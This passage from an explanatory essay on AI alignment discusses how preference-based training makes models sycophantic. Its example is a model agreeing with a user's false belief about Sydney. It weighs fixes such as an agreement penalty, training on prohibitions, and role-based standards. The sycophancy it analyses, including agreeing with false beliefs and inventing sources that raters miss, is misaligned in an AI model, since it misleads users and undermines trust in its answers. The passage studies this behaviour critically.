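Known biases can also be corrected within the usual approach. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the Sydney example, that penalty is 0.5, which cancels the advantage of agreeing answers and keeps the rate at 20%. But the developer has to know about the bias and have a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief.

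*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that such repairs can't solve the underlying problem. A rater who has to say which answer is better must reduce many considerations to one choice, and that choice still rewards agreement because agreement looks like quality. The paper concludes that developers should train systems mainly on what they must not do. It also claims that more preference data can't remove the bias. This is right if the same raters answer the same question, but different raters or questions might help. Prohibitions also depend on human judgement, since a rater who overlooks an invented source won't reject the answer or think to forbid inventing sources.

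In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the broader criticism that preferences leave out much of the meaning of people's values, that some values can't be measured on a common scale, and that a theory of how to satisfy preferences doesn't show which preferences are acceptable. They propose that AI systems should instead meet standards suited to their social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. We already judge doctors this way, expecting them to consider a patient's wishes but not to prescribe whatever the patient would choose.

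This approach clearly helps the user who is wrong about Sydney, because a standard that requires an assistant to correct factual mistakes leads to the right answer whatever the raters prefer. It helps much less with choosing a wine or the colour of a laptop, where the only standard is the buyer's taste. Many requests fall in between. When a writer asks for criticism of her first novel, a standard might require honesty but leave the tone up to her, and the system would still have to learn how blunt she wants it to be. Developers would also have to find out which standards people would accept, and part of the evidence for that would again be people's choices.
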